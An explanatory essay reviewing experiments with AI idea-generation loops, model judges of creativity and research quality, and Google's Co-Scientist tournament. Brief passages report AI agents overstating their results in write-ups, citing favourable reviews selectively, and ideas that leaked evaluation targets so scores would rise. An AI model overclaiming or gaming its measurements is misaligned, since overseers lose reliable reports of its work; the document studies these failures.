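Gwern expects the supply of ideas to compound because each stored idea can pair with everything else in the database. Adding an idea to a database of 1,000 items creates 1,000 new pairs, and each later idea creates more. If the critic accepts more than one pair in a thousand, each stored idea leads on average to more than one other, and the database grows at an increasing rate. Gwern cites a toy model by the economist Charles Jones in which innovation continues at a constant rate, or even explodes, although people pick the easiest ideas first.

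Generating more ideas may not make the best one much better. Ten times as many items give about a hundred times as many pairs. If the quality of each pair's idea were an independent draw from a normal distribution, the best idea would improve only from about 4.7 to 5.6 standard deviations above average, even with a perfect judge. For quality to compound, stored ideas would have to yield better combinations than the original facts do.

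They might well be worse. Suppose one pair in 1,000 gives a good idea, and the critic accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. From 1,000 pairs it accepts about 11 ideas, of which 10 are bad, and later passes build on those. Gwern raises this worry only in an aside, asking whether ideas need outside review before the loop saves them because the search is "dangerously self-adversarial". Searching half a million pairs for high scores will also find the bad ideas that the critic overrates most.

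The search would be expensive because almost all pairs of concepts produce nothing interesting. Gwern guesses from the human example that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and also mentions a hundredfold cost per task, but neither number comes from a measurement. Restricting the search to a user's own interests would save money but might exclude the pairs of distant concepts that matter most. Gwern therefore imagines companies running expensive daydreaming models mainly to make training data for cheaper ones.

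### Small trials by people who built such loops

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes building idea-mill, a similar system that used models including o3 and Claude Opus 4. When given two unrelated ideas, the models tended to connect them vaguely. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for example, they might propose a screen that uses "the networked nature of mycelium", with no workable account of what that would look like. The results improved when Goedecke restricted the input ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem to solve.

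Goedecke also had trouble getting random facts from the model, because repeated requests for a concrete fact kept returning the same small set. The solution was to ask for twenty facts about one discipline at a time and compile a list by hand. Filling the prompt with poetry and stray facts to imitate a wandering mind made no visible difference.

In the first version, Goedecke often couldn't tell whether an idea was good because the subject was unfamiliar. After switching to a problem in a familiar field, Goedecke could easily spot the valuable ideas, and a few seemed both new and promising. This is encouraging, but the final judge was a knowledgeable person, which is an outside signal, and nobody else assessed the ideas or tried them out.

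In another informal experiment, the Oscillating Creativity Machine, a model proposed three solutions to a problem such as climate change, picked the one it rated most interesting, wrote three variations on it, and repeated this for ten rounds. The final ideas disappointed the builder, who blamed the model's judgement but conceded that none of the candidates may have been good. Selection could also add little in each round, because the best of three random candidates is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose ratings correlate with quality at r = 0.3 would gain about a quarter of a standard deviation per round.

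*Daydream // Residue* (2026), an anonymous blog, publishes the output of a loop built to Gwern's design. The loop draws on saved articles, notes and earlier outputs, which avoids the problem of getting random facts out of a model. Most of its runs produce nothing that passes evaluation. These are all one-person projects without a comparison group, so they are more useful for showing what goes wrong than for estimating how often such loops succeed.

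### Whether distant concepts help

Random pairing may help models less than it helps people. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) had people and models borrow from an unrelated domain when generating ideas. Borrowing made people's ideas significantly more original, but not the models' ideas, which were more original than people's on average. The benefit grew with the distance between the two domains, and the highest-rated models gained only from the more distant half of the pairings. This supports Gwern's hunch that distant pairs matter most. The models also tended to borrow a concept's structure or function, while people borrowed surface features. In Goedecke's touch-screen example, the models likewise borrowed the network structure of fungi, but they failed to do anything with it.

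Newer models seem better at combining concepts. On the blending task in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), GPT-6 Astra got 76.7% of the maximum score for usefulness and 39.7% for basic originality, compared with 56.7% and 22.8% for the older Llama 3.3 70B. But the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall than Claude Opus 4.5.

A supply of new subjects may matter most when the model has no task. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) studied base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. When these models continued their own text, within a few hundred tokens they fell into repetition or boilerplate, such as website footers, and stayed there. Changing the subject periodically raised the scores for surprise and connection, although the judges were also models, from a different family.

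### How alike the ideas are

The repeated facts in Goedecke's trial reflect a wider tendency of language models to give similar answers to open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar request to 15 newer models and used Claude Fable 5 to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

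The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were still very repetitive. Of the 617 that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. If a loop generated a hundred such answers, only about 15 would give the judge a different metaphor.

Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also criticised how *Artificial Hivemind* measured sameness. That paper converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two answers as convergent if the similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and a style. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Without answers from people, we can't tell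 whether models repeat themselves more than a crowd would. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which should help a loop that draws new concepts on every pass.

Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the average distance between the embeddings of answers from different companies' models, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. On the alternate uses task, which asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a shoe, the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 varied real-world requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The larger fall might partly reflect similar formatting, since Patel and colleagues embedded each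 list of uses as a single text.

These distances are between models and don't show how varied any one model's ideas are. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured this variety by sampling ten possible next steps in a solution and grouping those with the same meaning. Larger or newer models in the Llama and Vicuna families did not consistently produce more distinct ideas, and sometimes produced fewer. A better model may therefore improve a loop's candidates without making them more varied.

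### Picking out the creative ideas

Some early results on selection were favourable. GPT-3 had scored below people on the alternate uses task when experts rated the answers. In *Brainstorm, then Select* (2023), Douglas Summers-Stay and colleagues had GPT-3 judge how novel and useful its own answers were. One of them wrote in a comment on Ethan Mollick's newsletter that the model could then do better than the human level. *Creative Beam Search* (2024) had a model generate deliberately varied drafts and choose among them, and people preferred the results to those of standard sampling. But that comparison changed both the drafts and the way of choosing, so it can't show how much the model's judgement contributed.

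Results from later tests of the judge alone look much worse. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, collected 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models. Human readers, shown one of each, found the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. A plot counted as creative if the model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all by people, so the judge missed 147 of the 150 human plots. Its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

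Most of this failure comes from the cutoff. The human plots scored 2.69 on average and the models' plots 2.02. Given the spread of the scores, and assuming a roughly normal distribution, the judge would rate a random human plot above a random model plot about 76% of the time. Such a judge could still help a loop that keeps the best of each batch, while a loop with a fixed cutoff would store almost nothing. However, the loop requires the judge to rank a single model's plots, which is probably harder than telling human plots from model plots.

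The judge was also inconsistent. Lu and colleagues asked it three times about each of 20 solutions to everyday problems, such as improvising a tool from household objects. Its three verdicts agreed in only 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected from coin flips, and more than half of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. In another test, asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory verdicts in about 20% of evaluations. Averaging repeated verdicts could reduce the random disagreement but would not correct the unanimous mistakes.

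Comparing ideas in pairs may work better, as it did for computer programs. Tan and colleagues used a pairwise judge on 30 solutions from the same collection of everyday problems, and its novelty ranking correlated at 0.80 with the human ranking. The sample is small and the result covers only novelty, so a solution could rank high without being practical. Training on human labels is another option. Language models trained on people's originality ratings of short stories predicted the ratings of English stories with a correlation of 0.81, but those ratings come from outside the model.

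### Reusing the winners

In *Recipes for Creativity*, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) tested something close to Gwern's compounding. A model wrote recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, a baking contest, and a scorer rated them by a rubric based on the contest's rules. The highest-scoring recipes became examples in later prompts. One of the resulting recipes was for crescent rolls with yuzu-flavoured tomatoes, prosciutto and matcha-parmesan cream.

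Repeated search raised the scorer's ratings from 4.00 to 4.71, but creativity, rated afterwards by four models, stayed at about 4.1. In runs of 5, 15 and 30 rounds, creativity averaged 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93. The scorer's rubric did not directly reward creativity, which makes the lack of improvement less serious, but the result still shows that a loop can keep improving on its own criteria without improving on related ones. The choice of scorer mattered more than the number of rounds. Final creativity was higher when a smaller model chose the recipes than when the same model wrote and scored them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that larger scorers may be less aligned with the final criteria, though shared preferences between the writer and scorer could also explain the result. Nobody baked the recipes, and one of the four final raters was the model that wrote them.

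### Giving the roles to different models

*ReMIND* (Sato, 2026) divides the work among several models, in stages loosely based on sleep and waking. A "wake" model at temperature zero gives a conventional answer to a prompt about two concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot. A "dream" model answers the same prompt at a much higher temperature, up to 10, which makes unlikely words far more common. A judge looks for the most novel idea in the dream text and reduces it to one sentence, which the wake model then develops into a coherent write-up.

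In one run about time and space, the dream text was mostly ordinary physics but included the stray word "pulley". The judge extracted the idea that time acts as a pulley turning paths through space, and the wake model developed it into a full speculation. The novelty score rose from 3 for the first answer to 5, the maximum. Another run proposed craft tiles with raised knots that interlock only when the pattern is correct. This idea seems more useful and would be easy to try.

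GPT-5.2 gave all the scores for novelty, coherence and relevance, and no people rated the ideas. None of the scores measured whether an idea was true or useful, so a physically meaningless pulley could get full marks. Sato acknowledges that using a language model to evaluate language models' output is circular. The gains were largest for the topics of time and space and mostly absent for tiling and craft, where the first answers already scored high for novelty.

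Teams that mixed models often gained more novelty than teams in which one model played every role. The three best combinations used Nemotron or Qwen for the wake role, and two of them used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the dream role. But mixing models does not reliably help. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), models took turns adding ideas to a shared list. A mix that gave stronger models more turns beat every individual model, and a mix that favoured weaker ones did almost as well. However, a team of the best models from five companies did worse than the strongest model alone.

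## Research ideas rated before and after the experiments were run

Almost nobody has tried the recipes and craft tiles that such loops produce. An idea for a machine-learning method is easier to test, because an experiment can show within months whether the method beats existing ones. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had experts rate the same ideas twice, first as written proposals and then as finished projects.

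### Blind ratings of written proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural-language processing to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding, mathematics or social bias. For each human proposal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic, using the same template. A model then rewrote all the proposals in a single style, after which experts in a small test could not tell the human proposals from the AI ones. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had written the proposals.

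The model's proposals came from a generate-and-judge loop. Claude searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and ranked those that weren't duplicates by comparing finished ideas in pairs over five rounds, without seeing any experimental results. Si also chose a separate set of proposals by hand from the same output. The table gives the reviewers' average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

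| | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the model | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three of Si and colleagues' tests, but the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance. The human writers also didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

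Reviewers mostly favoured ideas that sounded new. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only at 0.10 with feasibility. Rietzschel's students, by contrast, tended to prefer feasible ideas when choosing improvements to their own department.

The study can't show how much the model's ranking contributed, because reviewers didn't rate a random selection of AI ideas for comparison. The 49 ideas Si chose scored about half a point higher overall than the 49 the model chose, and only 17 ideas were in both sets.

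Si and colleagues also tested model judges directly by having them separate the quarter of proposals that reviewers had rated highest from the quarter rated lowest. The best judge, the same pairwise ranker as in the loop, was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But even when half of the reviewers sorted the proposals this way, the other half agreed with them only 56.1% of the time. The models' published scores are all consistent with a test of 60 proposals. If that was the size, the best judge got only two more right than guessing would, and the test was too small to distinguish a useless judge from a modestly useful one.

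The ranker had done much better in an earlier test. It compared pairs of machine-learning conference submissions, rewritten as proposals, and picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. Those proposals described completed work, which may have made the stronger ones easier to recognise. Some of the papers may also have been in the model's training data.

Duplicates limited what any judge could have achieved. Only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct, based on the similarity of their embeddings. In the normal model, choosing from 200 ideas instead of 4,000 lowers the expected maximum from 3.6 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

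### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the earlier study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from among them. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and the code, again without knowing whether a person or the model had written each idea.

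The table gives average scores before and after the work, and the correlation between the two across individual ideas.

| | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
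| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments were run, and lower on all four afterward. With 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores almost certainly isn't.

The design separates how good an idea looks from how good it turns out to be. Comparing only the finished projects would mix the quality of the ideas with the skill of the people who carried them out. Here, each researcher received an idea at random, reviewers used similar forms both times, and each idea's score after the experiment was compared with its score before. If the second panel had simply been harsher, scores for the human ideas should have fallen as far as scores for the AI ideas. The researchers spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared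 with 113 for human ideas. But reviewers found both kinds of project equally faithful to the original proposals and gave their code the same average score, so less careful work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the result.

For a generate-and-judge loop, the correlations between proposal and project ratings matter more than the averages. The human ideas kept their average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but the ones that reviewers had liked as proposals were hardly more likely than the others to do well as projects. If these experts, who had spent half an hour on each proposal, could not pick out the ideas that would succeed, a model trained to agree with them wouldn't necessarily do so either.

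It may still be possible to judge proposals to some extent. With 24 AI ideas, the overall correlation of −0.09 is compatible with anything from about −0.48 to 0.32. That range just includes r = 0.3, and a judge that accurate would still be useful in a large search. Each score also averaged only a few reviewers, who often disagreed, and this noise makes any real correlation look weaker.

### Why the proposals looked better than the projects

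Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments were run, nearly all reviewers considered the results, along with missing comparisons, computing requirements and weak measurements that few had thought about before. One wrote that an AI-generated idea for making models more empathetic did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

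Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could finish in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer named as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the rater to save time and money, and a later reviewer objected to this substitution. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions, so they explain only a small part of the drop.

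The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Newer papers may have overtaken some ideas, because the second panel could count work published up to December 2024, but the human ideas had aged just as much and kept their score. Many AI ideas had ambitious titles like "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting", and perhaps reviewers recognised a familiar technique more easily once they saw it as working code without the title. If so, a judge of novelty needs to see what a method does in practice as well as how the proposal describes it.

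Both studies covered only prompting methods, and the ideas came from a 2024 model. The final scores were still opinions, although they were about completed experiments. Newer models may write proposals that hold up better when tested, but nobody has repeated this experiment with them at a similar scale.

### Predicting which method will win

If experts' impressions are unreliable, a model might learn to judge ideas from past results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which record how well published methods do on the same benchmark. A model read the benchmark's goal and descriptions of two methods, without their results, names or dates, and predicted which had scored higher. The researchers checked the 869 test pairs by hand and kept the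 ideas in those pairs out of the training set.

The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25%. The table gives the results for the main test and for 705 pairs with outcomes reported in 2024 or later, taken from other fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

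| Judge | Language benchmarks | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no reasoning | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version trained to reason first | 72.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

(The best version differs between the two columns.)

So a small model can learn a good deal about which methods win, but in other fields it was no longer clearly better than GPT-5, which had received no such training. The test in those fields may have been harder because it included pairs with nearly equal scores, which the main test left out. On 1,750 pairs that another group had collected, a trained Qwen3-8B scored 67.5%, compared with 20.1% for the untrained model.

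Some of this skill probably comes from recognising which method is newer. Leaderboard scores rise over time, and a description of a method often shows roughly when it was developed, even without a date. On the pairs with the largest differences, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer idea had won. One learned to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although it had no dates. This shortcut would not help in a loop where one model generates all the candidates at about the same time.

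Accuracy was also lowest on the closest pairs. The model trained to name the winner was right on 70.9% of them, compared with about 85% of the rest. A loop most needs an accurate judge for close decisions among the best candidates. The data also included only methods that had done well enough to be published, while most ideas in a large search fail. Mule and colleagues note that they have not shown how well their judge works for shortlisting new ideas.

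### Predicted results as a reward

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used predicted results to train a generator, a method they call LM2LM. The generator, Qwen3.8-27B, proposed changes to how a small language model is trained. A proposal's true quality was the resulting drop in validation loss, a measure of how badly the small model predicts text it has not seen. They estimated that measuring this drop for every proposal during reinforcement learning might take 25,600 training runs of 45 GPU-hours each and cost over $16 million.

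GPT-6 Sol therefore predicted the gains. Its prompt contained the measured results of 100 earlier experiments, and its parameters stayed fixed. Qwen learned from these predictions, with a bonus for variety and a penalty for repetition. At three points during training, the researchers ran the current proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its prompt, bringing the total to 200 experiments.

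The researchers measured every proposal on ten tasks kept out of training by doing a real training run. For ordinary language models, Qwen's proposals raised the loss by an average of 0.0079 bits per byte of text before Qwen was trained, and lowered it by an average of 0.0171 afterward. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by an average of only 0.0062, even with 300 experiments in its prompt. The trained Qwen also did better with diffusion language models, which build a text by filling in or refining many parts of it.

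A smaller model trained on GPT-6 Sol's verdicts wrote better proposals than GPT-6 Sol did, which is good evidence that judging can be easier than producing for this kind of idea. The judge and the trained generator were different models, and the experimental records were an outside signal, so this wasn't strictly self-judging. But GPT-6 Sol had access to real results both when judging and when writing its own proposals, so access to the records alone can't explain the difference.

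The records had to keep up with the generator. In a comparison run, the judge kept its original 100 records throughout. Early in training, it ranked pairs of the generator's proposals correctly 72% of the time. By step 128, it was right only 37% of the time, worse than guessing. With fresh results, its accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. If predictions and true gains are jointly normal, accuracy on random pairs corresponds to a correlation of

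r = sin(π × (accuracy − ½)).

The judge with fresh results therefore had an r between about 0.34 and 0.56, while the one with old records ended at −0.40.

For example, the judge with the original records wrongly predicted that a certain change to the optimizer, the rule for updating a model's parameters, would help a model called NanoChat. It predicted gains of 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward scale, but the true result was a loss of 1.46. The generator kept receiving high scores for such changes, and their share of its NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79%. In the main run, the first round of real experiments showed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

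The choice of which proposals to test also mattered. Testing random current proposals instead of the highest-rated ones reduced the final gain from 17.1 thousandths to 10.8. But a judge that started with 200 records and never got new ones still led to a gain of 14.8. So fresh results accounted for only a small part of the improvement at the point where Lin and colleagues compared the variants. The advantage of fresh results might have grown with longer training, as the judge with old records became less accurate.

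### Running every idea

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) judged ideas by experimental results instead of predictions. A language model proposed ideas and wrote the code to test them, a program ran the experiments, and the results went into the prompt for the next round. Some new ideas combined earlier successful ones, and others had to differ from what the model had already tried.

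One task was to improve the training of a small model for mathematics. In ten rounds of 50 ideas, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The other task was to train a small language model to a given level of performance as fast as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

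Feedback helped even when the model generated the same number of ideas. On the speed task, GPT-5 found better ideas in three rounds of 80 with feedback than in 240 ideas written without seeing any results. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped finding improvements early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 continued to benefit from more rounds.

The best score on the mathematics task may overstate the gain. The researchers chose the best of hundreds of ideas by accuracy on one set of problems and reported accuracy on the same set, so luck may account for part of the score. They also did not check whether the winning ideas work for larger models or other data. A loop that relies on measured results can still go wrong if the generator can interfere with the measurement. During early development, some ideas let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, until the researchers changed the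 evaluation to prevent this.

When Si and colleagues used the experimental results for reinforcement learning, the average idea got better but the best idea didn't. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. On the speed task, the number of ideas proposing one of two simple changes rose from 51 to 119 out of 128. Ambitious ideas often failed to run and received no reward, so the model learned to suggest ones that were easy to carry out. A researcher looking for one excellent idea would prefer the earlier, more varied set. The problem was that the training rewarded a good average. Judging errors weren't the cause, because the scores came from real experiments.

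### Questions without a score to improve

The goal of these searches was to improve a single number. Much research begins with a question instead, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and let it run its own experiments as an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results.

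They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped the most ambitious of these within ten hours, after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

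The agents' weak response to criticism was a bigger problem than poor judgement of the finished papers. The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the paper and a conference's review form. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, one expert complained that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The model's review had also noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not establish this. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better experiment. The reviews also listed the decisive flaws among many minor ones, which made it harder to see what to fix first.

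Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognised this or would have rejected any paper. Some evidence suggests that the agents believed favourable reviews too readily. An outside AI reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviews were much more negative.

Two projects are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and they found a few of the agents' results interesting. One was that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

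*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups claimed more than the results supported. Even with a measurable target, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked, running experiments evidently doesn't guarantee a good idea or an honest account of it.

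Epoch AI's result covers only one method, and human researchers do not routinely invent a method as good as the one in a particular successful paper either. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from better research rather than from knowing what to look for.

### How much of an idea comes from hints

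A person who asks a model for research ideas usually supplies part of the answer, by naming a problem, some related papers or a promising type of method. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured how much help of this kind a model needs to arrive at the idea of a paper it has not seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the idea and gives a probability for each possible answer. A second model, which knows the paper, chooses the answers. If the first model gave the chosen answer a probability p, the answer costs

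−log₂ p bits.

For example, if the model gave "computer vision" a probability of 0.30 as the paper's field, learning that this is correct counts as 1.74 bits. An answer the model was already certain of would count as 0 bits. The questions continue until the model proposes an idea that a judge, GPT-5.5, accepts as essentially the same as the paper's. The proposal has to include the paper's main object of study and how that object works, but it doesn't have to match the paper's exact wording.

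Without a guide, the model could draw the answers at random from its own probabilities. It would then give the same sequence of answers with a probability equal to the product of the individual probabilities. If K is the total cost in bits, including a charge when the judge accepts the proposal only some of the time, it follows that

probability of reaching the idea without help ≥ average of 2^(−K) over guided runs.

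Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 needed the least help, with a median of 69.9 bits. At that median, the model's chance of reaching the idea unaided is at least about 1 in 10²¹. The true probability may be much higher, because the formula gives only a minimum and better questions could reduce the number of bits.

These numbers help separate a person's contribution from a model's. Choosing one idea from a list of 4,000 conveys at most 12 bits, so Si's manual selection could have added only a small part of the information in the proposals. Someone who answers a model's questions about the topic, the mechanism and the missing details can easily convey several times as much, and may end up with an idea that was largely their own.

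The 70-bit figure measures how hard it is for a model to reach one particular idea. The model could still have good ideas, because many others may be just as good. Similarly, a model can write an excellent essay even though it would almost never produce a specific existing essay word for word. The test also relies on a model to decide when two ideas are the same.

When Wen and colleagues chose at random among Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the median fell to 55.8 bits, which raises the guaranteed probability about 18,000-fold. Specifying the right one of three models adds only 1.6 bits, and the median still fell because each model is much closer than the others to some of the ideas.

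## Google's Co-Scientist: ranking hypotheses by tournament

Researchers can often try a training method on a small model within hours, but testing a hypothesis about a drug or a bacterium may take months of laboratory work, so choosing which hypotheses to test matters even more in biology. In a Google and MIT survey of 637 American and British researchers, nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (described in Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

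Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, ranks them in a tournament where a language model decides each match, and builds on the winners. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe how it works and how they tested it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. *Nature* published the current version in May 2026.

### Six agents and a tournament

A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as which experimental methods are available. Six agents, all Gemini 2.0 models with different prompts, then work on the goal. A supervisor agent divides the computing time among them.

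The generation agent searches the web for relevant papers and writes the initial hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. The reflection agent reviews them. A quick review without web search discards the obvious failures. A full review then looks for papers that support the hypothesis, contradict it or already contain it. A deeper review splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately.

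The ranking agent holds matches between pairs of hypotheses. For highly ranked ones, it simulates a debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, and names a winner. Lower-ranked ones get a single short comparison. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the ranking agent can pair similar ones more often.

The evolution agent revises the top-ranked hypotheses. It may combine or simplify them, fill gaps from the literature, or deliberately write hypotheses that differ from them. Its versions enter the tournament alongside the old ones, so a bad rewrite can't remove a good original. The meta-review agent then summarises why hypotheses won or lost, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round, without changing the models' parameters. Suppose the goal is a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and nine reviews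 in ten notice when a candidate can't get from the blood into the brain. The summary makes sure that all later reviews check for this.

The judging agents have only a modest advantage over the generator. Both the generator and the judges can search the web, but the reflection agent searches for evidence about a specific finished hypothesis, and the ranking agent compares two hypotheses side by side. Side-by-side comparison also helped models choose among their own programs. Scientists can add their own reviews and hypotheses, which give the system an outside signal.

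### What an Elo rating measures

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis enters at 1200. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how fast ratings move. If A is rated 1300 and B 1200, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a win by A moves A to 1311.5 and B to 1188.5. A loss by A is more surprising, so it moves the ratings further, to 1279.5 for A and 1220.5 for B.

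Under this rule the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good the hypotheses are. A tournament among a hundred worthless hypotheses would still have a leader well above 1200. A rating measures only how often the judge prefers a hypothesis to others in the same tournament. For example, if one hypothesis is rated 200 points above another, the judge is expected to prefer it about 76% of the time.

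Gottweis and colleagues' largest test uses these ratings alone. For each of 203 mostly biomedical research goals, they split the hypotheses into ten equal groups by when the system produced them. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest. On 15 especially difficult goals, the ratings showed no sign of levelling off.

The rise in ratings shows that the judge rates the later hypotheses higher, and they may well be better. But the system writes them with the judge's earlier criticisms in its prompts and derives many of them from previous winners, so the judge would probably rate them higher even if they were no better. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not directly optimise the rating. However, the rating determines which hypotheses the evolution agent develops, and they call it a key metric guiding the feedback loops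 in their supplement.

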